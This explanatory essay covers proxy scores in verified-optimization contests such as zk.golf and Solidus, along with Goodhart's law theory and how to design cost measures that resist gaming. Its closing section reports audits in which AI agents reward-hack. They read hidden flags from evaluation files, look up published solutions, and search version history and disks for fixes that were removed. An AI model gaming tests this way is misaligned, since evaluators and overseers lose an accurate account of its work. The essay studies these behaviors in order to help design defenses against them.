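# Proxy metrics in AI-driven optimization contests, and how to design cost measures that resist gaming

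## What a verified-optimization contest is and how it is scored

In a verified-optimization contest, people and AI agents submit technical artifacts, such as circuits, compilers or proofs. A machine checks that each entry is correct, then computes its score, a cost given by a fixed formula. It ranks the correct entries by score, usually with the lowest first. Several such contests opened in 2026, most of them around cryptography, and some organizers openly invite AI agents as well as people.

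The score stands in for the intended cost, which is whatever the organizer wants to reduce, such as computing time, hardware requirements or user fees. The correctness check covers only the requirements written into it, and the score covers only what its formula counts. An entrant who optimizes hard enough may therefore lower the score without lowering the intended cost.

### A circuit small enough to count

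Many of these contests concern zero-knowledge circuits. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. To produce such a proof, a developer first rewrites the computation as a circuit, which is a system of equations over a finite field (whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed prime p). When the research group 0xPARC (2022) described the problem of verifying these circuits, the usual form in production was the rank-1 constraint system, or R1CS. Each equation in an R1CS, called a constraint, sets the product of two linear combinations of variables equal to a third linear combination.

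Take the function y = x³ + x + 5. Cubing x takes two multiplications, so a literal translation needs two helper variables, v₁ for x² and v₂ for x³:

```
x · x = v₁
v₁ · x = v₂
(v₂ + x + 5) · 1 = y
```

For x = 3 the prover fills in v₁ = 9, v₂ = 27 and y = 35. This assignment, (1, 3, 9, 27, 35) with the constant 1 in its customary place at the front, is the witness. If x is private and y is public, the verifier learns that the prover knows some x that gives 35. (With a function this simple the verifier could just solve for x. Real circuits use functions that are hard to invert.)

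The circuit has three constraints. It also creates three variables, v₁, v₂ and y, in addition to the input x. Each new variable counts as one allocation, so a score that adds constraints and allocations is 6.

But the last constraint only multiplies by 1, which is a waste of a constraint. An entrant can fold the addition into the line before it:

```
x · x = v₁
v₁ · x = y − x − 5
```

Removing v₂ and one constraint lowers the score by a third, to 4. One constraint can't be enough, because a single product of linear combinations has degree two and the function has degree three. But the prover still does the same two multiplications and two additions to find the witness, and whether it produces the proof any faster depends on the proof system.

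zkSecurity's *Introducing clean, a formal verification DSL for ZK circuits in Lean4* defines the two properties that establish whether a shorter circuit still computes the right thing. Soundness means that every witness that satisfies the constraints also satisfies the specification, the formal statement of what the circuit must do. Completeness means that for every allowed input, an honest prover can find a witness that satisfies the constraints. For example, if the specification requires x to be a bit, the constraint x · (x − 1) = 0 has both properties because it allows x to be 0 or 1 and nothing else. Replacing it with x = 0 keeps the circuit sound, since 0 is a bit, but makes it incomplete, because an honest prover whose x is 1 cannot satisfy the constraint.

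Failures of soundness are the more dangerous kind. Deleting x · x = v₁ from the cubic circuit lets the prover choose v₁ freely, so for x = 3 it can "prove" y = 1000 by setting v₁ to 992 divided by 3 in the field. As 0xPARC pointed out, it can be impossible to tell whether anyone has exploited a missing constraint in production. A contest that rewards deleting constraints tends to produce this bug unless something catches it.

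### Four parts, and what people trust each one for

Every contest of this kind has a specification, a correctness check, a score and a leaderboard. For the cubic, the specification is the equation y = x³ + x + 5. Entrants and the organizer trust the specification to capture what the organizer meant, which no machine can confirm. They trust the correctness check to accept only entries that meet the specification, and this trust can be very strong because a proof checker can do the checking. They trust the score to represent the intended cost, but whether it does is an engineering judgment that no proof covers. They trust the leaderboard to publish the ranking accurately, and in some contests it also gives each record to the next entrant as a starting point.

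This division is attractive because the part people must audit can be much smaller than the part a proof covers. For example, *apc-optimizer*, a verified optimizer for constraint systems listed in Lean's package registry, Reservoir, has a small set of files that a careful reader should audit. The implementation folder needs no audit because a proof covers it. Contest organizers can likewise read the specification closely and ignore how strange the entries look.

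### What a Lean proof guarantees

Most of the contests below rely on Lean, a programming language in which people also write mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes two easily confused questions, whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem's statement means. Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

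Lean proofs can be checked at different levels of strictness. In everyday use, an editor shows a double blue check mark beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted a proof of it, given the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The mark appears even if one of those earlier theorems relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem exposes such gaps; a complete ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms. Another tool replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that code added to the record without a kernel check.

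None of this is enough against an entrant who wants to cheat. The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", regardless of the submitter's intent, and recommends checking them with a judge program called comparator. The organizer writes a challenge file that states the theorems without proofs, and the entrant returns a file that proves them. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, a pass guarantees that the entrant proved the same statement using only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepted the proof. Comparator also compares every definition the statement depends on, so an entrant cannot redefine "less than" and prove something easier. In its strictest mode, it checks the proof with several independently written kernels.

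Trusting a verified proof still requires four assumptions: Lean's logic is consistent, comparator and the sandbox around it work, no bug affects all the kernels at once, and the formal statement, which a person wrote, matches the intended problem. The last assumption is by far the weakest. PutnamBench, a widely used test for AI provers, contains 672 university competition problems in Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that when the company ran its prover on all of them in August 2026, the prover found 28 problems (one in 24) whose formal statement did not match the English one, and staff confirmed each correction by hand. In each of those cases, a correct proof of the formal statement would not have proved the intended problem.

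Industrial work has a similar weakness. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) proves in Lean that a constraint system from the company StarkWare is sound, but states that the theorem depends on the Lean model matching StarkWare's actual code. Still, the verification revealed a place where the design needed additional range checks. It also made StarkWare's engineers more comfortable pursuing aggressive optimizations, because they knew someone would verify the result.

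Another limit arises when a challenge asks the entrant to supply a definition as well as a proof. Reservoir gives the example of a task that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The organizer wants the entrant to supply "true" or "false" and prove the hypothesis equivalent to that answer. But an entrant can supply the hypothesis itself, prove in one line that it is equivalent to itself, and pass. The documentation therefore requires an additional check for every entry of this type. A circuit contest is always of this type, because the circuit is a definition that the entrant supplies. Such a contest works only if the theorems the entrant must prove about the circuit are strong enough to rule out useless circuits.

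### zk.golf

zk.golf is the contest that follows this recipe most closely. zkSecurity, a firm that audits zero-knowledge systems, opened it on 2 July 2026. In *zk.golf*, Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026) trace the contest to an experiment with SHA-256, a standard hash function. The team wrote a specification of the function's compression step by hand in Lean and asked language models for an R1CS circuit with proofs attached. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 produced a reasonable circuit in a couple of nights, with light steering. The team then asked for aggressive optimization, and the model occasionally tried an unsound shortcut, failed to prove it, and abandoned it.

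That last detail is the main argument for letting untrusted models write circuits. Checking an RSA signature takes a few lines of ordinary code, but a circuit for it needs many tricks for handling big integers, and human reviewers lose track of the ranges and assumptions. Proving the circuit correct is mostly tedious bounds analysis and rewriting of equations, and language models will do any amount of it. They are unreliable, but that stops mattering once the kernel rejects whatever they get wrong. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen write that the models "cannot fool the theorem prover", which is slightly stronger than Lean's own documentation allows, since it lists remaining assumptions. Still, the claim seems right about where the risk lies, which is now in the specification and the score rather than the circuit.

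For each challenge, zkSecurity writes a formal interface that fixes the types of the input and output, the assumptions about the input that someone else must check, and the specification that the circuit must guarantee when those assumptions hold. Entrants write their circuits in Clean, zkSecurity's circuit language inside Lean. Clean has one operation that creates new variables, with a recipe an honest prover uses to compute their values, and another that adds a constraint. It also has lookups, which test whether a value appears in a table, and it allows one circuit to contain another. A finished Clean circuit bundles the circuit itself with its assumptions, its specification, and proofs of soundness and completeness. The proofs for a larger circuit can then use the smaller circuit's specification in place of its constraints.

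An 8-bit adder from zkSecurity shows what an interface looks like in practice. The inputs are two numbers x and y and a carry. The assumptions are that x and y are below 256 and the carry is 0 or 1. The specification is that the output z equals the sum modulo 256 and the output carry c equals the sum divided by 256, rounded down. The circuit checks that z is a byte and c is a bit, and then adds one constraint:

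```
x + y + carry − z − 256 · c = 0
```

The proof also needs the field's prime, p, to be larger than 512. If p is 257 and both inputs are 0, a cheating prover can answer z = 1 and c = 1. The left-hand side is then −257, which equals zero in this field, so the circuit accepts 0 + 0 = 257. Few reviewers would notice this problem by reading the constraint, but trying to prove the circuit correct exposes it.

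zkSecurity's adder would not qualify for zk.golf, because it tests z with a lookup, and entrants must prove that their circuit is pure R1CS. Without the lookup, the circuit has to build z out of eight bits. A straightforward version allocates those bits and the carry, uses nine constraints to force each to be 0 or 1 and a tenth for the addition, and scores 19. But the addition already determines the lowest bit once the others are known, so an entrant can write that bit as a linear combination of the rest. This removes one allocation and one constraint, which lowers the score to 17. Much circuit golf consists of repeating moves like this at a scale where they are no longer obvious. General-purpose compilers such as Circom's also remove redundant variables and linear constraints, but they cannot tailor their optimizations to one function.

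The score on zk.golf is the number of allocations plus the number of constraints, for circuits over the prime field of BN254, an elliptic curve common in zero-knowledge systems. Entrants must also prove these counts in Lean, and comparator checks the proofs, so nobody can misreport a score. Completeness is required because otherwise a circuit that no prover can ever satisfy would get the lowest score and win.

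The organizers add challenges over time. By late August 2026 zk.golf had one for the hash function BLAKE3, according to dan31's *zkSecurity tweet*, an item on zkSecurity's news board. A commenter there asked whether the task covered BLAKE3's output of any length or only the fixed 32-byte hash, since the choice changes the circuit a great deal. Such details matter in any specification, because two contests "about BLAKE3" could otherwise rank quite different things. In November 2026 zkSecurity's *zk.golf* still described the score as "currently" the plain sum, as it had in July.

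Other teams also use this safeguard. Axiom used AI agents to verify hash circuits of the virtual machine OpenVM and required their work to pass comparator, specifically to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI system satisfies the measure without doing the task.

### Other contests

The design varies more than the common name suggests, and most of the variation is in how much of the contest a proof covers.

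| Contest | What entrants improve | Validity check | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zk.golf | Zero-knowledge circuits | Lean proofs of soundness, completeness, R1CS form and cost | Allocations plus constraints |
| Solidus | A compiler for Ethereum contracts | A frozen Lean theorem must still prove | Total gas on a private test suite |
| better.codes | A proof of a security bound | Pinned Lean statement, comparator, kernel | Proven bits of security (higher is better) |
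| Parameter Golf | Language models | Contest constraints and a merged pull request; no proof | Bits per byte on held-out text |
| Lean Refactor Arena | Existing Lean proofs | The proof compiles and its statement is unchanged | Combined percentage for shorter, cheaper proofs (higher is better) |

Solidus is a compiler that turns contracts written in Solidity and Yul into code for Ethereum's virtual machine, and a single Lean theorem establishes its correctness. Paradigm, an investment firm, runs a contest in which entrants rewrite the compiler to produce contracts that use less gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. Paradigm's *Submit a record* requires that the modified compiler builds, that an audit finds no unexpected axioms, and that the frozen specification still goes through Lean. Anyone may start from an earlier record. The proof covers every contract the compiler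 might meet, but the score is based only on the contracts in a test suite that Paradigm keeps private. The log in Paradigm's *Beat a Formally Verified Compiler* (2026) begins on 22 July 2026 with the original compiler at 90,698,381 gas and reaches 60,779,473 on 30 July, a fall of 33% over thirteen records. One entry on 25 July cut gas by almost 19% from the previous record.

The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced the better.codes contest on 20 August. Entrants prove a lower bound, in bits, on the security of one building block of modern proof systems, and the bound they prove is their score. The target is 128 bits. (The organizers also call this quantity soundness, which here means how hard it is for a cheating prover to succeed.) Unlike most engineering goals, this one can be scored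 directly, so there is no separate cost formula to exploit.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf uses no theorem at all. Its entries are language models, and the score is the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text from FineWeb, a web dataset. CodeSOTA (2026) lists one accepted entry at 1.081 bits per byte over three training runs. The entry's title includes "Legal TTT", meaning test-time training that stays within the rules, a label that circuits on zk.golf don't need.

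The newest of the group scores proofs themselves. *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026) describes an entry to the Lean Refactor Arena that shortened proofs by 74.04%, cut the work Lean does to process them by 80.08%, and scored 100% on a third component, "zero-shot". Its combined score was 84.71%, the plain average of the three, so the entry had no room to improve on a third of the score. Before calling any AI model, the entry ran eight families of mechanical text edits, and these alone raised its mean score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8.

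ECDSA.Fail is another such contest. The Ethereum Foundation lists it among the open challenges that have already advanced their fields, and its field is quantum circuit design. Designers there often count Toffoli gates, three-qubit operations that are resource-intensive under error correction, so the practice of ranking by a count extends from constraints to quantum hardware.

### If the score halves, has the intended cost fallen?

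In some contests, a better score translates almost directly into a real saving. Verifier.cash is a contest to shrink a program that checks zero-knowledge proofs on the Bitcoin Cash network. The forum thread *Optimized Groth16 verifier contract for BCH (Verifier.cash initiative)* records the best compatible entry shrinking from 230 KB by more than 55% in a day, and later to 35,143 bytes. The number of transaction inputs it needs fell from 13 to 5. The network has to carry every byte, so the saving is real as soon as the program runs there. Solidus's score is nearly as direct a measure, provided the private suite resembles the contracts people deploy.

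Constraint counts are a less direct measure of the real computation required. TIG Foundation's *zkp circuit optimization*, a similar R1CS contest, assumes that smaller circuits remove an obstacle to real use, which it identifies as the computation needed to generate witnesses. But a sum of allocations and constraints does not measure how long each variable takes to compute. It also ignores the proof system, which matters as well. On the blog of the company Succinct, Rothblum reports that the prover Flock is about 10 to 40 times faster than Plonky3 and hundreds of times faster than Spartan for the same hash functions. Flock achieves this by proving batches of a fixed Boolean circuit. Halving a constraint count over BN254 could be a minor saving by comparison.

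An organizer also can't simply time the winning circuits, because in November 2026 zkSecurity still planned to build R1CS backends, the code that would hand a Clean circuit to a working R1CS prover. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once people optimize it as a target. When a score on zk.golf falls by half, an organizer can be almost certain that the circuit is correct and that the sum is half what it was, but would have to time a prover to learn whether it now finishes sooner.

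## Why optimizing a score separates it from its purpose

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart made the remark that became Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he recalls that central banks had begun in the early 1970s to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust explained part of this, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures that the banks had picked as targets. Goodhart commented that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. He meant this as a throwaway line and had no deeper analysis behind it.

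The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in a 1970s essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011). He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his examples, Soviet planners turned sensible summaries of a factory's output into targets, and a nail factory would produce its largest nails to meet a target for total weight and its smallest to meet one for the number of items. In Texarkana, contractors who were paid for pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to specific test items. They argued that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a better score on that test, but most people found this scandalous. An entrant in an optimization contest can make the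 same defence more fairly, because the rules do define winning as a better score.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin's reading of Goodhart. In her example, the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

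A contest can have one of these problems without the others. A constraint count could stop predicting proving time, as Goodhart would expect, while the circuits stay as good as before. The failure Campbell described is more harmful, because the circuits get worse as people try to lower the count.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted these failures by cause in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores high enough on M. A Goodhart effect occurs when this selection breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. They describe four variants, which the examples below illustrate with invented numbers.

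Regressional Goodhart arises when the score equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting the best score favors lucky entries as well as good ones. Suppose 100 entrants submit provers whose true running times average 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and the organizer's stopwatch adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. The best recorded time will typically be about 7.2 seconds, but that prover's true time will be about 7.8 seconds, because a fifth of its apparent lead over the average is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric, but it is also the mildest form of Goodhart's law. The winner is still much faster than average, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests correcting for the effect with Bayes' rule. Exact counts have no stopwatch error, but whatever a count leaves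 out will act like noise if it varies haphazardly between entries.

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization pushes entries outside the range where anyone observed the relationship between the score and its purpose. Suppose an organizer scores circuits by constraint count after timing circuits of 20,000 to 40,000 constraints and finding that proving takes a tenth of a millisecond per constraint, or 2 to 4 seconds. The prover also loads a key file in parallel, which takes 1.5 seconds for any circuit. Nobody notices because proving took longer in every test. Cutting a circuit to 15,000 constraints reduces the user's wait to 1.5 seconds. Cutting it further to 5,000 lowers the score by two-thirds, but the user still waits 1.5 seconds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. The same problem can occur without a sharp break, when a simple formula fits well in the observed range and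 badly beyond it. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolation and rates it as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone mistakes a correlation for a cause and acts on it. Suppose that among earlier compilers, every 100 fewer lines of source code came with 1% less gas use, because careful programmers write both tidier code and better optimizers. A team that trusts this pattern in good faith deletes 1,000 lines of comments, expects a 10% saving and gets nothing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent example for AI systems. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a learned scorer may come to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers of the same quality.

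Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. The standard illustration is the cobra effect, named after a possibly legendary reward for dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. A contest that pays $100 for each new record can be exploited in a similar way. An entrant who finds a way to cut a circuit's score from 1,000 to 800 earns $100 by submitting it immediately, but $20,000 by submitting 999, then 998 and so on down to 800. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe agents who exploit the regulator's later use of the metric to select. If an organizer deploys whatever ranks first, someone who wants a backdoor in production only has to win with a circuit that contains one, and the specification is the main obstacle to doing so.

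*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that its "regressional" category doesn't resemble anything the original law was about. Both objections seem fair. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves write that adversaries work through the other mechanisms and that the variants often occur together. The labels are mainly useful because the remedies differ. For example, more careful timing helps with noise but doesn't stop someone from deliberately gaming the measure.

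### A resource that nobody counts

In an optimization contest, a score often separates from its purpose because entrants move cost from places the score covers to places it doesn't.

Suppose a design uses x units of one resource and y units of another. The intended cost is x + y, but the score counts only x. A design works only if xy = 1,000,000, so using less of one resource means using more of the other.

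| x (the score) | y | Intended cost, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 100,010 |

Moving from x = 1,000 to x = 10 improves the score a hundredfold but raises the intended cost about fiftyfold, from 2,000 to 100,010. Every design in the table is valid, so a proof checker would accept them all, and an entrant could reach x = 10 without ever thinking about y.

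The upper rows matter too. From x = 10,000 down to x = 1,000, the score and the intended cost fall together. An organizer who compared the two at that stage would have found the score an excellent proxy. But the intended cost is x + 1,000,000/x, whose slope is 1 − 1,000,000/x². The slope is zero at x = 1,000 and negative below it, which means that every further unit saved on x costs more than a unit of y. Nothing in the scores themselves marks the turning point. (On zk.golf, y might be the number of terms in each constraint, which the score ignores.)

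Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed the general problem in 2020. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes their framework as having constrained resources and a partially specified goal, an idea from the economics of incomplete contracts. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), they concluded that leaving some of what people care about out of an AI system's objective can be catastrophic once the system uses its resources optimally.

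The table shows that optimizing the score can make the intended cost much worse only under two conditions. The omitted quantity has to trade off against the counted one, and it has to be able to become very bad. If the rules cap y at 4,000, the best available score is x = 250, with an intended cost of 4,250. That is about twice the optimum, which is disappointing but far less than fifty times.

### Effort follows the reward

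People's effort can shift in the same way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. In their model, an agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer, or principal, gains a benefit B(t) but sees only signals of the effort, s = μ(t) + ε, where ε is a normally distributed error with covariance matrix Σ. The wage is linear in the signals, αᵀs + β, and the agent dislikes risk to a degree r. The agent picks the efforts that maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Knowing this, the principal picks the reward rates α that maximize

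```
B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα
```

The last term is the price of making the agent's income depend on measurement error.

Their main results concern the case where only total effort matters to the agent, so an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another. If the signals cover only the first task, any reward for it pulls all the effort away from the second. Suppose an entrant has ten days to divide between cutting constraints and speeding up witness generation, and the value to the organizer is the product of the days spent on each. An even split is worth 25. If the score counts only constraints, the entrant spends all ten days on cutting them, and the value is 0.

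The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even when one task is easy to measure. More generally, the harder it is to measure an activity, the weaker the case for rewarding other activities that compete with it for the agent's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of paying teachers by test results, which critics expected would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that a similar problem can arise even when the agent is risk-neutral, if the principal's benefit is too hard to observe.

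A contest can't pay a fixed wage, because ranking by score is itself a strong incentive. Two of the other results carry over better. First, an employer who can't reward a task can instead limit the activities that compete with it. A contest can do this with a validity rule, such as a ceiling on witness-generation time. Second, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first. An organizer could likewise run a contest for the inner loop of a circuit and pay engineers a salary to write the interfaces and documentation.

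The model assumes that effort is scarce, but an AI entrant that can run for another night doesn't have to neglect one task to do another. It still has no reason to do the unrewarded task. Extra effort also can't remove a trade-off like xy = 1,000,000, because the trade-off limits which designs are possible.

### Can a score be impossible to hack?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Skalse and colleagues formalized reward hacking for this setting in 2022 and, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi, proved several results on the general existence of policies that hack a reward, for different reward functions and sets of policies.

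Whether a contest score can be hacked depends on which entries are valid. A score is unhackable on a set of valid entries if no switch from one entry to another improves the score while raising the intended cost. In the table above, counting only x is unhackable if every valid design has x of at least 1,000, but it becomes hackable if the set includes any design with a lower x.

When entrants have more freedom, the condition is nearly impossible to meet. Suppose the intended cost is x + y, the score is 2x + y, and entrants can adjust x and y independently. Reducing x by 2 and raising y by 3 lowers the score by 1 and raises the intended cost by 1. A move like this exists for any two weighted sums, unless the score is just the intended cost multiplied by a positive constant. (A score that gives everyone the same number is also unhackable, for what that's worth.)

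A realistic score can be hackable without being bad, because the definition treats a loss of 1 and a loss of 98,010 alike. In the xy example, three hackable scores might count y at half, a tenth, and none of its proper weight. At half weight, the winning design has x ≈ 707 and y ≈ 1,414, for an intended cost of about 2,121, which is 6% above the best possible. At a tenth, the winner's intended cost is about 3,479, or 74% too much. Only the third score is disastrous, because it puts no limit on the intended cost.

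Counting a resource badly is much better than leaving it out. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) makes the same point about schools. If the measured outcome is half reading and half arithmetic, art and science count for nothing, and adding even a crude measure of them can help a lot.

### When the effect is weak, strong or absent

Another line of theory concerns what happens on average as optimization pressure rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal, ξ is the discrepancy, and higher is better. They model optimization by selecting only the cases with the highest M and examining G among them.

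The answer depends on whether the goal G or the discrepancy ξ more readily produces extreme values. Extreme values are far rarer under a normal distribution, which has a light tail, than under a power law, which has a heavy one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then M and G are negatively correlated among the top values. Intuitively, an enormous M is more likely to result from an enormous ξ than from an enormous G.

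That analysis assumed that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped this assumption and distinguished four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens to the goal as optimization of M intensifies |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | It rises to its maximum, and M stays correlated with it |
| Benign | It rises to its maximum, although the correlation fades to zero |
| Weak | Its expected value stays below some level short of the maximum |
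| Strong | Its expected value falls to its minimum |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that the strong case can be catastrophic, meaning that the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

When G and ξ are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, and a is larger than b, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for a high threshold m

```
E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) · m
```

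In the stopwatch example, a is 1, b is 0.25 and c is 0, so the coefficient is 0.8 and a fifth of the winner's lead was luck. This case is benign because the expected goal keeps rising with m, so improving the score is still worthwhile. However, the correlation between M and G among the top entries shrinks towards zero, so the leaderboard becomes a poor guide to which of them is best.

If a does not exceed b, a better score can predict a worse result, even without a heavy tail. Let the goal's variance a be 1, the discrepancy's variance b be 4, and their covariance c be −1.5, so that the discrepancy varies more than the goal and tends to move against it. Regressing the goal on the score then gives a coefficient of −0.25. This would happen in a contest if the tricks that improved the score most also tended to damage the artifact.

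For heavy tails, Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the largest discrepancies occur where the goal is smallest. The expected goal then falls in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the threshold and k is the exponent of the discrepancy's power law. With k = 3, raising the threshold tenfold cuts the expected goal a hundredfold. A lighter tail (a larger k) makes the fall steeper, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. This comes from the particular dependence they chose, so it isn't a general rule. But it does show that an organizer would have to know how the discrepancy varies with quality, as well as the shape of its tail.

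In practice, contest organizers know neither of these things. The models also treat entries as random draws from which the organizer keeps the best, but a capable entrant can deliberately search for differences between the score and its purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warned that its experiments used models too weak to manipulate their proxy, and that the regularities it measured might break down with stronger models.

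### Why many proxies hold up anyway

Optimizing a number doesn't always separate it from its purpose. Verifier.cash counts bytes that a network actually has to carry, and better.codes scores the security level itself. Campbell himself considered the American census and cost-of-living index relatively immune to distortion, and wanted people to study why.

Some of this robustness is just a lack of pressure. Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote was protected by elaborate precautions and the census by few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently nobody had used the census figures for political decisions. A proxy may have a good record from before the contest only because nobody had a reason to game it.

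But some proxies stay useful even when people optimize for them. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) considers a prediction formula whose inputs people will later manipulate at some cost to themselves. If that cost grows with the square of the manipulation, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the formula, so halving every weight cuts the bias to a quarter. If the designer also knows the costs of manipulation, a manipulation-proof predictor exists. That is a strong assumption for a contest open to AI agents, since finding a trick may take less effort with every new model.

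Firm limits on the ratio of intended cost to score give a simpler guarantee. Suppose the intended cost of every valid entry, however unusual, is between 0.8 and 1.2 times its score. If a new entry halves the old score, its intended cost is at most 0.6 times the old score. The old entry's intended cost was at least 0.8 times that score, so the intended cost has fallen by at least 25%. Any score reduction of more than a third must lower the intended cost, no matter how the entry was optimized, but a smaller reduction might not. In the xy example, the ratio has no such limits. It is 2 at x = 1,000 and 10,001 at x = 10.

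It seems most useful for an organizer to aim for a score that can't differ very much from the intended cost on any valid entry. The score doesn't have to equal that cost or even track it closely. A high correlation among past entries can't establish this limit, because it has to hold for entries that nobody has written yet.

### Questions for an organizer

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, attributes the failures of metrics to four causes: data that is easy to collect but irrelevant, imperfect correlation between the metric and the goal, correlation mistaken for causation, and confusion about the goal itself. These causes and the formal results suggest questions to answer before a contest opens.

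- What is the intended cost, in what unit, and do all the organizers agree on it? If one of them wants faster proofs and another wants cheaper hardware, they have to settle that before any formula can help.
- What could an entrant make worse in order to improve the score, and how much worse could it get? The organizer should count each such quantity, cap it, or have an argument that it can't grow.
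- Over what range of scores has anyone measured the intended cost? If the measurements stop at 20,000 constraints and the winner will probably have 5,000, the organizer is extrapolating.
- If someone changed the score and nothing else, would the intended cost change too? It would for a byte that the whole network has to carry, and it wouldn't for a line of comments.
- How would someone win who cared only about the prize? Manheim calls this exercise "pre-gaming". He also warns against closing every loophole by dictating methods, because that shuts out good new ideas as well.
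- At what score would further improvement stop mattering? Manheim suggests using some metrics as a standard to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. A contest over the xy designs that closed at x = 1,000 would have ended with the best one.

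## What AI agents do when a score can be gamed

A flawed score does little harm until entrants find and exploit the flaw, which AI agents often do. Researchers who audited agents in 2026 found reward hacking in nearly every model they tested, at rates from a fraction of a percent of runs to most of them.

One of the largest audits used cybersecurity challenges, in which an agent must break into a practice system and return a hidden string called a flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 frontier models on 23 challenges under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. All but one model cheated, either by searching the web for published solutions or by reading the flag from files that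 belonged to the evaluation. Kouremetis contrasts this rate of cheating with a US government audit that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs for a similar benchmark. Cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs under ordinary instructions, which is the closer comparison.

Putting the answers out of reach doesn't stop agents from looking for them. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models including Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 twenty hard repair tasks from Linux and two other large open-source projects. Each project's later history contained the real fix, so Gui deleted that history, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Nearly every model still looked for the fix. Typically, a model began with honest work and, when that stalled, searched the project's version history, then the raw storage beneath it, and then the rest of the disk.

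Gui chose tasks hard enough to provoke this behavior, so the results can't show how often it typically occurs. The classification also seems harsh in places. Gui puts queries about installed packages in the most severe category, but two of the twenty tasks concern how software links to or depends on a package, and an honest engineer might well run the same queries for those.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, since succeeded by version 5.2, reports attempts to cheat separately from successes. On a large family of coding tasks used in training, the model earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. On tasks that several models shared, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Most attempts presumably failed because the environments had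 few flaws to exploit.

All these figures measure what agents did, and similar behavior can have different explanations. A search can find a loophole without understanding what people wanted. An agent can recognize that it is departing from the intent and do so anyway. An entry can also follow every rule in a way the organizer didn't anticipate.

### Blind search

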